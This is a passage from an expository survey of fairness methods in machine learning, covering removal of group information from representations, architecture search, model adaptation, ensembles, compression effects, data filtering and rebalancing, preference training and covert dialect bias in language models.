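None of the flows removed all group information from $Z$. Parikh and colleagues trained new classifiers, called probes, to recover the group from $Z$, and recorded the AUC of the best one. For marginal invariance, it was 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular data, close to guessing, but 0.62 and 0.64 on the X-rays, down from 0.98 with standard training. On the Dutch data, removing the overall difference slightly raised the AUC for identifying sex among people with the same label, from 0.77 to 0.79. The encoder has to treat men and women with the same label differently to make the overall distributions match when base rates differ.

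Adversarial training was far worse at removing information about sex on the X-rays. The researchers tried eight adversary strengths with five random seeds each, and probes could still recover sex. In the results they report in detail, the probes' AUC was about 0.95, even though the equalized odds gap with the ordinary adversary was only 0.03 or 0.04. A small fairness gap therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone. The training adversary's failure to recover it doesn't prove this either, because a new probe may succeed.

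A broader trial on the same X-rays tested 51 configurations once each. With Zemel and colleagues' prototypes, probes could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.76. After another method was applied, linear probes did little better than chance, but more flexible probes reached 0.83 to 0.91. MMD lowered the probes' AUC to 0.51 at its most effective setting, but the AUC for finding fluid in the lungs fell from 0.84 to between 0.80 and 0.82 across its settings. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits from removing group information because the methods in those studies had removed only some of it.

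### The argument that removal is futile

Jones and colleagues argue that complete removal can't improve accuracy when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Their argument is about marginal invariance and starts from three premises:

1. An input consists of features $X_D$ that the disease causes and features $X_A$ that the patient's group causes.
2. Standard training produces a representation $Z_{\text{std}}$ that depends on exactly the features that help to predict the label in the training data.
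3. A representation $Z_{\text{fair}}$ that is independent of the group can't depend on $X_A$, so it depends only on $X_D$.

They call removal effective if $Z_{\text{std}}$ contains information about the group in the training data and $Z_{\text{fair}}$ contains none. By premise 2, a standard model contains that information only if $X_A$ helps predict the label when $X_D$ is already known. Removal can therefore be effective only if the training data are biased in the sense defined at the start.

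They call removal harmless if $Z_{\text{fair}}$ keeps everything in the input that helps to predict the label in the test data. Writing $I$ for mutual information, premise 3 gives

$$I(Y; Z_{\text{fair}}) \;\le\; I(Y; X_D) \;\le\; I(Y; X_D) + I(Y; X_A \mid X_D) = I(Y; X_D, X_A).$$

Removal is harmless only if the two ends are equal, which requires $I(Y; X_A \mid X_D) = 0$, so the test data must be unbiased. Since the same distribution can't be both biased and unbiased, removal can be both effective and harmless only if the test data differ from the training data. The proposition doesn't establish how large the loss will be, or that removal will help when the data do differ.

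### 660 training runs

To find out when removing group information helps in practice, Jones and colleagues damaged training data in the three ways described earlier (deletions, blurring and flipped labels). For each of eleven combinations of image collection and protected attribute, they trained standard, adversarial and class-conditional adversarial models five times on the original data and five times on each damaged version, for a total of 660 runs. They tested every model on undamaged images.

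When the training data were also undamaged, adversarial removal lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all eleven combinations. It lowered accuracy most where the groups were hardest to tell apart. Jones and colleagues suggest that in those cases the features revealing the group are more entangled with those revealing the disease, so removing the group features damages the disease features.

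With damaged training data, removing group information helped only when the damage was blurring and the groups were easy to tell apart. Blurring changes how the disease looks in one group. Accuracy then rose for the group with the blurred images and held steady for the other. Removal helped little after deletions or flipped labels, and it made results substantially worse for both groups when they were hard to tell apart. The class-conditional version showed the same trends.

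These runs test a popular method that may not remove all group information. Jones and colleagues chose settings at which the adversary did no better than always guessing the larger group, but Parikh and colleagues' probes could still recover sex from X-rays after adversarial training. The harm in the undamaged data may therefore come partly from unstable training, and the benefit after blurring may come partly from removing only the most obvious traces of group information. Blurring the images of half of one group's sick patients also creates a cruder difference than late diagnosis would.

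### Premises a defender could reject

Premise 2 is the easiest to doubt. Jones and colleagues concede that a model trained on too little data, or for too short a time, may pick up group information that doesn't help it. Removing that information could then reduce overfitting, as other restrictions do. They question whether this matters for large networks with plenty of data. But in Parikh and colleagues' X-ray experiments, class-conditional removal cut the probes' AUC from 0.98 to about 0.6, while the AUC for diagnosis fell by only 0.01. The networks had evidently encoded much more about sex than they needed, even with over 100,000 training images. Parikh and colleagues therefore recommend reducing group information to the lowest level compatible with accurate and fair predictions, not to zero. There is also evidence that X-ray models that encode less about patients' groups tend to be fairer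 at new hospitals.

Disease features can reveal the group by themselves, so the clean split assumed in Premise 1 may not hold. If twice as many men as women have a disease, its signs on an X-ray are evidence that the patient is a man. A representation containing only those signs would still fail a test for marginal invariance, so finding group information in a model doesn't show that the model uses a shortcut.

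Premise 3 is not true in general, because an encoder can use the group to cancel a difference. Suppose a blood test reads ten points higher in one group at every stage of a disease that is equally common in both. Subtracting ten points from that group's results makes the groups look alike and loses nothing relevant to the diagnosis. This removal is effective and harmless on the same distribution, although it depends on $X_A$. Removal cannot be both effective and harmless when base rates differ and the input reveals the group, because the best predictions then have a different average in each group, and no representation independent of the group can reproduce them.

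A defender of removing group information can also reject the test for harmlessness, because it requires the model to keep whatever predicts the recorded labels, and those labels can be wrong. For example, when recruiters mislabelled a random third of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified, only a model that couldn't identify the group still approved its strong applications. Predicting the recorded labels less accurately is an advantage in such cases. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, however, adversarial removal did little to repair the damage from flipped labels.

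## Architecture, pretraining and compression

Two models trained on the same data with the same loss can still differ in how they treat groups if they differ in the inputs they receive, their architecture or the pretrained model they start from. Compressing a trained model to save memory can also change the gaps between groups.

### Hiding the group, supplying it or splitting the output

A "blind" model isn't given the protected attribute, but it can often infer the group from other inputs, as with sex in the census data. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, imagine a bank that ignores applicants' sex but sees that one of them has worked as a nurse. The model can infer that the applicant is probably a woman, and the bank can't delete employment history without losing information it needs.

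An "aware" model receives the group as an input, which helps when the same measurement means different things in different groups. For example, an aware model can correct for the blood test that reads ten points higher in one group, while a blind model with a single cut-off will overdiagnose that group or miss disease in the other. But awareness is a drawback when the labels are biased, as they were when the recruiters marked group B down.

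Another design shares most of the network but gives each group its own output head, a final layer that learns only from that group's examples. Wang and colleagues tested it using 50,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object, with colour standing in for the protected attribute. Five kinds of object were 95% in colour and the other five 95% in greyscale. In the test data, every kind appeared equally often in both. A network with standard training got 89.0% of the colour test pictures right. A network trained only on greyscale pictures got 93.0% of the same colour pictures right, so relying on the link between colour and object type had clearly reduced accuracy.

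| Design | Accuracy on colour and greyscale pictures |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.5% |
| Oversampling the rare combinations | 89.1% |
| Adversarial removal (two versions) | 83.8% and 84.1% |
| One head that predicts object and colour together | 90.3% |
| Separate heads, using only the matching one | 88.9% |
| Separate heads, adding their scores | 92.0% |

The best design picks the label with the highest total score across heads:

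$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \sum_d s_d(y, x)$$

Here $s_d(y,x)$ is the score that the head for group $d$ gives to label $y$. Presumably the colour head favours objects that appeared mostly in colour during training and the greyscale head favours the others, so adding the scores cancels much of the bias. Using only the head that matches the image's group works less well because that head was trained on only 250 images each of some kinds of object. Adding the scores also lets the finished model work without information about anyone's group.

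Adversarial removal probably failed because it destroyed useful features. Even when a network was trained only on colour images, a linear classifier could use the network's features to tell colour images from greyscale ones 82% of the time.

Separate heads also beat adversarial removal on celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise 34 attributes such as smiling. Average precision, weighted to count men and women equally, was 76.3% with separate heads, 74.7% with standard training and 71.9% with adversarial removal. Oversampling did best, at 77.6%, but it did worse than standard training when the groups looked very different and the rare combinations had few examples. Separate heads therefore seem most useful for severe imbalances. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime*, a 2021 follow-up, found that bias mitigation methods become much less effective when training data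 are scarce.

### Searching for a fairer architecture

In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) asked whether some architectures are fairer than others for face identification. The software turns each photograph into a representation and looks for the closest match in a gallery. A photograph's rank is the number of pictures of other people that are closer to it than the right person's picture, so a rank of 0 is a correct match. They measured fairness by the difference between the average ranks of men and women.

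"Rethinking Bias Mitigation: Fairer Architectures Make for Fairer Face Recognition" trained 29 existing architectures with various losses, optimisers and learning rates, in 355 runs on two gender-balanced datasets, CelebA and VGGFace2. Among reasonably accurate models, error and rank disparity were only weakly correlated (0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2), so choosing the most accurate model is an unreliable way to get a fair one.

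The researchers then searched for new designs, starting from the most accurate architecture, which repeats a block of three operations. Each operation had nine options, giving 729 possible architectures. They searched over the loss, optimiser and learning rate at the same time, because the best settings differ between architectures. A Bayesian optimiser used earlier results to predict which configurations would have both low error and low disparity. It trained each candidate briefly and continued training only the promising ones.

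On CelebA, the best design had an error of 3.2% and a rank disparity of 1.96, compared with 11.3% and 4.6 for ArcFace, a standard model. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives ArcFace's error as 4.35%. On VGGFace2, the new design had a slightly lower disparity than the architecture it came from (0.23 versus 0.27) but a slightly higher error (3.66% versus 3.56%).

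Dooley and colleagues also combined their designs with an older remedy, randomly flipping some training labels of the better-served group. They highlight that this cut one design's disparity from 2.18 to 0.03, but it more than doubled the disparity of the other two CelebA designs and raised their error to over 12%.

Without retraining, the new designs were more accurate than the existing architectures on six other face datasets. Gender was the only demographic attribute used in the search, but the new designs also had smaller gaps between age groups on one dataset and generally better results across races on another. The gaps were still large, but the VGGFace2 design had a difference of 18.8 points between the best and worst age groups, compared with 21.1 to 28.9 for the alternatives.

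Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in architectures. Their experiments show that architecture and training settings strongly affect bias, but not that data affect it less, since every model in a comparison was trained on the same data.

### Adapting a pretrained model

Many developers now start from a pretrained model and adapt some or all of it. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, studied this with TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables. It reads a whole labelled dataset as context and predicts the label of a new case from the examples in it. Each example $i$ gets an attention weight $\alpha_i$, and the probability of a label is the total weight on examples with that label. The weights are

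$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp\big(k_i \cdot (u \odot s(u))\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(k_j \cdot (u \odot s(u))\big)},$$

where $k_i$ describes the example, $u$ describes the new case and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. The small network $s$ determines which features of the case count most.

In a simulation with two large groups and two small ones, cases from the large groups typically put 97% of their attention on their own group. Cases from the small groups put only 23% on theirs, so predictions for the small groups depended mostly on other groups' examples. Kim and colleagues retrained only $s$, which contains 0.016% of the model's parameters, using Group DRO on groups inferred by clustering. The small groups' attention to their own examples rose to 56%.

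They also tried adapting other parts of the model on five datasets, including ones about income and credit default. The groups in the test were combinations of attribute and label:

| Part adapted | Share of parameters | Worst-group accuracy, standard objective | Worst-group accuracy, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input adapter | 0.06–0.16% | 45.5% | 66.6% |
| Encoder | 99.2% | 48.4% | 68.9% |
| Everything | about 100% | 48.0% | 69.0% |
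| Decoder | 0.8% | 48.7% | 71.9% |
| Only $s$ | 0.016% | 47.3% | 72.6% |

The objective mattered far more than the amount of adaptation, and the choice of pretrained model mattered little. Without adaptation, TabPFN scored 47.9% and four other recent tabular models scored between 47.5% and 48.6%. Part of the gain from Group DRO may come from predicting the rarer label more often, since the clusters were formed separately within each label.

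The method can also reduce worst-group accuracy where it is already high. On census data from Massachusetts, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%, although the average over three states rose by 4.3 points.

Adapting a model for average performance can favour the groups it already serves best. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, built speech recognisers from a pretrained audio encoder and a language model. They adapted the language model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Errors fell for every group, but the ratio between Black and Asian speakers' error rates grew. Using a bigger encoder didn't remove the disparity between groups either. At all three encoder sizes, the worst-served group started with about twice the error rate of the best-served group.

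### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks that differ only in their random starting weights and training order. *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) reported that fairness emerges from this averaging without any fairness objective, but it mostly compared results across labels rather than demographic groups.

Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, found a similar benefit when the groups were men and women. On celebrity photographs, an ensemble of 20 networks raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for men, who started with lower accuracy, and by 0.7 for women. On chest X-rays, results for women improved so much that they overtook those for men, and the gap was smallest with only three networks. They also found that training on equal shares of each group can be a poor choice if the task is harder for one group.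 For the celebrity photographs, training on 80% men made the gap 3.4 points smaller than an even split did, and slightly raised overall accuracy.

Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, found that ensembles often help the better-served group more. In classifying faces as younger or older than 40, an ensemble of ten models raised accuracy by 2.2 points but widened the gap in true positive rates between men and women by 1.7 points. Neither group lost accuracy, since the true positive rate rose for men and stayed the same for women, while the false positive rate fell for both, and more for women. The result therefore conflicts less than it seems to with that of Claucich and colleagues, who compared accuracy on data balanced by sex and label.

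Schweighofer and colleagues explain the uneven gains by how much the networks disagree. If $p_n$ is the probability that network $n$ gives to the correct label, averaging $N$ networks lowers the loss on that example by

$$\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n p_n\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \ln p_n.$$

If two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their average loss is 0.65, but their averaged prediction of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. If both had predicted 0.6, averaging would change nothing. A group on which the networks disagree more can therefore gain more from averaging. To test this, the researchers built one group's examples from two different pictures of a type of clothing and the other group's from the same picture repeated twice. The networks disagreed more about the first group, and only that group benefited from the ensemble.

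Setting a separate threshold for each group brought the gap back to that of a single network and kept the ensemble's extra accuracy. *OxEnsemble* (2025) points out that this requires group labels, which don't come with an image. The gains in earlier studies were not guaranteed, so it formally describes when ensembles improve fairness.

### Pruning and quantisation

Developers compress models by pruning, which deletes weights or whole layers, or by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) gave an early warning that compression can harm some groups more than others. Pruning 95% of the weights of a network that recognised blond hair reduced its accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the false positive rate rose from 0.9% to 1.4% for men, a relative increase of 49.5%, and from 4.1% to 4.4% for women,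 a relative increase of 6.3%. The pruned model also missed more blond people, and this error rate rose more for women (7.7 points) than for men (5.3 points). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that compression harms groups unevenly than that it always harms the smaller group.

Hooker and colleagues suggest that pruning preserves overall accuracy by sacrificing accuracy on rare examples. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) likewise found that pruning did the most damage to rare and complex classes. Kolluri and colleagues describe another explanation, from *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022), in which the effect on each group depends partly on how close its examples are to the decision boundary. Suppose the cut-off for approval is 0.5 and compression shifts every applicant's score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An applicant who scored 0.7 will almost certainly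 stay approved, but one who scored 0.55 has a 16% chance of rejection. A group with more borderline scores will therefore see more decisions change.

In their own experiment, Kolluri and colleagues removed layers from the top of the largest speech encoder and retrained the part that connects it to the language model. The table gives word error rates:

| Layers removed (of 32) | All speakers | Black speakers | Asian speakers |
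|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% |

Removing two layers improved the overall result but made it worse for Black speakers. A developer who checked only the overall result would have approved the change. However, the researchers trained each version only once, so a change of 0.9 points might partly reflect chance. Removing eight layers widened the gap from 13.5 to 24.5 points, mainly because errors nearly doubled for both groups, and the ratio between the groups' errors stayed at about two. Gaps between accents in another collection of recordings did not clearly widen.

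Quantised language models show less consistent effects. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantised versions on 13 bias datasets. Even where the overall bias score didn't change significantly, 13–14% of answers changed on two multiple-choice datasets and 21% on a set of conversations. Answers the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, which fits the borderline explanation. Making a model less certain before quantising it caused more of its answers to change.

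The changes in bias mostly cancelled out across models but could be large for one group in one model. On a question-answering test, the share of biased answers about men rose by 1.6% on average but by 18.6% in one small model. In a larger model, biased answers about short people fell by 14.1%. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found more stereotyping and unfairness but less toxic language. Hua and colleagues, however, found that bias didn't consistently rise or fall and that using a larger model didn't consistently protect against these changes, so a developer can't predict which groups will face more bias without testing the compressed version.

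*Fair-GPTQ* (2025) tries to prevent the damage during quantisation. It takes a standard method that compensates for rounding errors and adds a constraint against unequal stereotyping by gender, race and religion. Using more bits is a simpler precaution. In Hua and colleagues' tests, 8-bit quantisation significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

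## Language models and image generators

Language models and image generators can produce almost any text or picture, and they learn from huge collections of web pages and captioned images that nobody has labelled for the purpose. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) prompted the image generator Imagen for clip art of a manager talking to a secretary. The managers came out as men and the secretaries as women. No single picture is wrong, but together they repeat a stereotype. Other harms include politically slanted answers and, as with other models, higher error rates for some groups, such as people who write in a minority dialect. Measures like equalized odds are hard to apply because there is no fixed list of outputs to count, whereas a credit model gives one kind of answer, which the bank can check against what borrowers later did.

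Training usually has several stages, each of which can reduce bias or add to it. In pretraining, a language model predicts each word of a text from the words before it, so every word in turn serves as the label for the loss $-\ln p$. An image generator learns to produce pictures that fit their captions. Developers then fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, and train it further on choices that people or another model made between answers.

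### Filters that add bias

In 2022 OpenAI reported that a safety filter had made an image generator more biased. While preparing DALL·E 2, the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from a training set of hundreds of millions. It tested the filters by training two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men.

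The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men and that the classifiers were also biased. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* repeats this explanation. The company had also set the filters to remove anything doubtful, and most of the roughly 5% of the data they discarded broke no rule.

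The repair was reweighting. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs are then a third of what is left, and doubling the weight of each dog picture restores the balance. To avoid choosing such categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, drawing equally from both. Each picture then got the weight

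$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}.$$

For dogs this ratio is (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5, and for cats it is (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75, so a dog picture again counts twice as much as a cat picture. The classifier has to be fairly crude, because if it learned the filter's exact rule, it would give every surviving picture the same weight and the weighting would have no effect.

With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original levels, and GLIDE behaved much more like the unfiltered copy. But that copy also produced mostly men as chief executives. The weights correct for the filter's effects but not for bias already in the original data.

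Filters for toxic text, such as slurs and threats, can harm the groups that such text targets. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four detoxification methods to the language model GPT-2. All four depend on comments that people labelled as toxic or harmless, and one simply continues training the model on the harmless ones. The researchers measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per word. Higher perplexity means the model predicts a text less well.

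PPLM, a detoxification method, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on White-aligned versions of the same tweets. That ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers increased the strength of another method, GeDi.

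Xu and colleagues blame the labels and the way the comments were sampled. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, a labelling error like that of the recruiters who marked down career breaks. And because much abuse targets minorities, classifiers learn to treat the words that name them as signs of toxicity, even when every label is right. GPT-2 is an old model, but *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes the same problem in pretraining data. Filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

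### Keeping toxic text in the data

Filtering has another cost. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were also the worst at recognising it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, therefore tried adding toxic text. They trained language models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Then they detoxified the models in several ways. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts about minority groups:

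| Detoxification | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but every treatment then worked better. Steering finds directions in the model's internal numbers that separate toxic from harmless text, and shifts the numbers away from toxicity while the model generates an answer. Li and colleagues suggest that a concept which is rare in the training data has to share its direction with unrelated concepts, so pushing against it disturbs those as well. For a concept with direction $v_i$, a vector of length 1, they measure this sharing as

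$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

In a tiny artificial model, this number fell as they added examples of the rare concept.

Weak steering raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text only slightly, from 2.62 to 2.65. Strong steering raised it to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model, so the setting with the lowest toxicity score in the table also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The toxicity scores come from an automatic rater and don't measure whether the models handle minority dialects any better, which is where Xu and colleagues found the damage. Anyone who obtained the 4chan model without steering would also have a more toxic model than the clean one.

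### Balancing pictures and captions

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested whether balancing web data could remove stereotypes from CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture and is used in many other systems. They trained more than 150 models, most on a billion picture-caption pairs. Reweighting is more likely to work at this scale than in the smaller networks described earlier, because a model trained on each example only once or twice can't easily memorise it.

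Their algorithm deals with two kinds of bias. Representation bias means that a group's share of the data differs from a target share $\pi$, and association bias means that the group goes together with something else, such as an occupation. Let $s$ be 1 if a pair shows or mentions a woman, and let $y$ be 1 if it shows or mentions a nurse. The algorithm looks for a weight $q$ for each pair such that

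$$\big|E[q\,(s-\pi)]\big| \le \epsilon_R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|E[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\big| \le \epsilon_D.$$

With both tolerances at zero, women make up a share $\pi$ of both the weighted data and the nurses in it. The researchers used each pair's weight as the probability of keeping it, which discarded about 10% of the data.

CLIP's bias towards the caption "man" over "woman" for general pictures depended heavily on whether the last tenth of training used balanced data. A developer can therefore reduce representation bias with a short round of fine-tuning on balanced data. Links between gender and occupation changed only gradually, depending on how much of the whole training used balanced data.

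A link between gender and occupation can also persist through something associated with both. Even if the data contain equal numbers of male and female pilots, a model may still link pilots to men because cockpits contain machinery, which may appear more often with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers also tried to break these indirect links by removing the association between gender and a list of objects such as "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced representation bias but made association bias worse, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many constraints at once.

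Balancing removed many pictures of people. Models trained on the rest were better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures to captions, a task that often involves people. With better-filtered data and a newer design, matching no longer got worse. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then showed this model pictures of a man and a woman and asked which had a given job. Balancing cut the largest gap between the sexes from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on more varied pictures. Most of the gap remained, and they conclude that developers need to combine balancing with other methods.

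### Swapping the group in a sentence

Text allows a more direct kind of balancing. In counterfactual augmentation, a developer copies a sentence, changes the group and trains on both versions:

- The surgeon washed his hands.
- The surgeon washed her hands.

Suppose "The surgeon washed" comes before "his" 80 times in the data and before "her" 20 times. Standard training pushes the model's probabilities towards 0.8 and 0.2. If developers add a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped, each word occurs 100 times and both probabilities move towards 0.5. The method imposes equal shares regardless of how many surgeons are women, so a developer who wants the model to reflect the actual workforce needs a different target.

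A developer can also use the pairs in the objective. If $s(x)$ is the model's score for a sentence, say for toxicity, and $x'$ is the swapped version, a penalty on

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|s(x_i) - s(x_i')\big|$$

pushes the model to score both alike.

Swapping goes wrong when the group matters to the meaning. Changing "she" to "he" in "She is six months pregnant" makes the sentence false for almost everyone. "That's so gay" is usually an insult, unlike "That's so straight", so the two shouldn't get the same toxicity score. Grammar also causes trouble, because "her" can correspond to "his" or "him". In Karri and Mallireddy's experiment, simple pronoun swaps lowered accuracy. A word list can't turn one dialect into another, because dialects also differ in grammar.

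### Training on preferences

After pretraining, a developer can show the model pairs of answers to the same request and train it towards the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with an ordinary loss. Let $y_w$ be the preferred answer to a request $x$, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the probability that the model gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability that it gave before this stage. Then

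$$h = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \ell = -\ln \sigma(\beta h),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move. At the start $h = 0$ and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answers are the ones that avoid stereotypes or treat two political parties alike, such answers become more common.

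Any information about fairness in the loss comes from the pairs. Some developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and these models can also be biased. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a finding that they often disfavour text in African American English and are on average 4% less accurate on it.

Preferences can also differ between groups. Suppose everyone in group A, 70% of the raters, prefers one answer, and everyone in group B prefers the other. The average loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta h)$ for group A's answer is 0.7, which gives group A a loss of 0.36 and group B a loss of 1.20. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the largest group loss instead:

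$$\min_\theta \max_g \; E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\,\sim\, D_g}\big[-\ln \sigma(\beta h)\big],$$

where $D_g$ holds group $g$'s preferences. In the example, both losses become 0.69 and the model favours neither answer. Training raises the weights of groups with high losses, much as Group DRO does. (The abbreviation GRPO more often refers to group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated method.)

The researchers tested a version with a squared loss on Gemma-2B, a small language model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It lowered the highest loss of any country and raised the lowest accuracy. If they numbered the countries in the order they list them, the two that needed more weight were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India or China, so a shortage of examples wasn't the problem.

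Their model receives the person's country as part of the request, so it can learn a different answer for each country. This is useful for predicting opinions, but it doesn't produce one answer that everyone would accept. Training also treated the most popular answer in each country as the preferred one, so people who disagree with most of their compatriots had no influence. Ramesh and colleagues add that the method offers little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and that it can lower average performance.

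### Overt and covert bias

Later training seems to change what models openly say about groups. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave 77 language models sentence openings such as "We are". Nearly all the models with only pretraining produced completions that favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with later training did. Bias can still appear after later training when nobody names the group.

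Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, showed this with a method from the study of human prejudice. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, along with translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am so happy". They put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of adjectives like "lazy" or "intelligent". For an adjective $w$ and pairs of texts $t_i^{\text{AAE}}$ and $t_i^{\text{SAE}}$, the score is

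$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{P(w \mid t_i^{\text{AAE}})}{P(w \mid t_i^{\text{SAE}})}.$$

A positive score means the model associates the adjective with African American English. The researchers repeated the test with unpaired tweets because speakers of the two dialects also write about different topics.

Across 12 models, including GPT-4, the adjectives most strongly tied to African American English were more negative than the stereotypes about African Americans that Americans reported in any survey since 1933. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of the others. When defendants were guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of those who wrote in the dialect and 22.8% of the others. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random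 errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't explain it.

Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They rated the favourability of the adjectives each model produced on a scale from −2 to 2. When the models were asked explicitly about African Americans, the score rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When they were given text in African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a significant change. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of feedback. It is still plausible that feedback improved only the explicit descriptions, because common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat dialects alike.

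Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar split using words instead of dialects. Their preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), reports that GPT-4 looked nearly unbiased on existing tests. On questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, for example, it correctly said so 98% of the time. The researchers then gave models a list of words and had them write one of two group names after each. If $N(s, X)$ is the number of words from list $X$ that the model pairs with group $s$, the bias is

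$$\frac{N(s_a, X_a)}{N(s_a, X_a)+N(s_a, X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b, X_b)}{N(s_b, X_a)+N(s_b, X_b)} - 1,$$

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a complete match with the stereotype. In one trial, GPT-4 gave "girl" five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" five sciences and two humanities. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

The eight models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In the strongest result, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. This may partly reflect associations with the colours themselves, since English speakers often associate black with mourning and danger. The bias was weaker, but still present, with African and Arab names. The researchers also had the models make decisions, such as which of two invented candidates should apply for which job. GPT-4 tended to recommend the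 white candidate for the executive post and the Black one for the secretarial post.

Training against open prejudice may even contribute to hidden prejudice. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that this training amplified bias in word associations because it made the models less likely to represent race. A model that doesn't represent "black" as referring to people may not apply what it learned about avoiding racial stereotypes.

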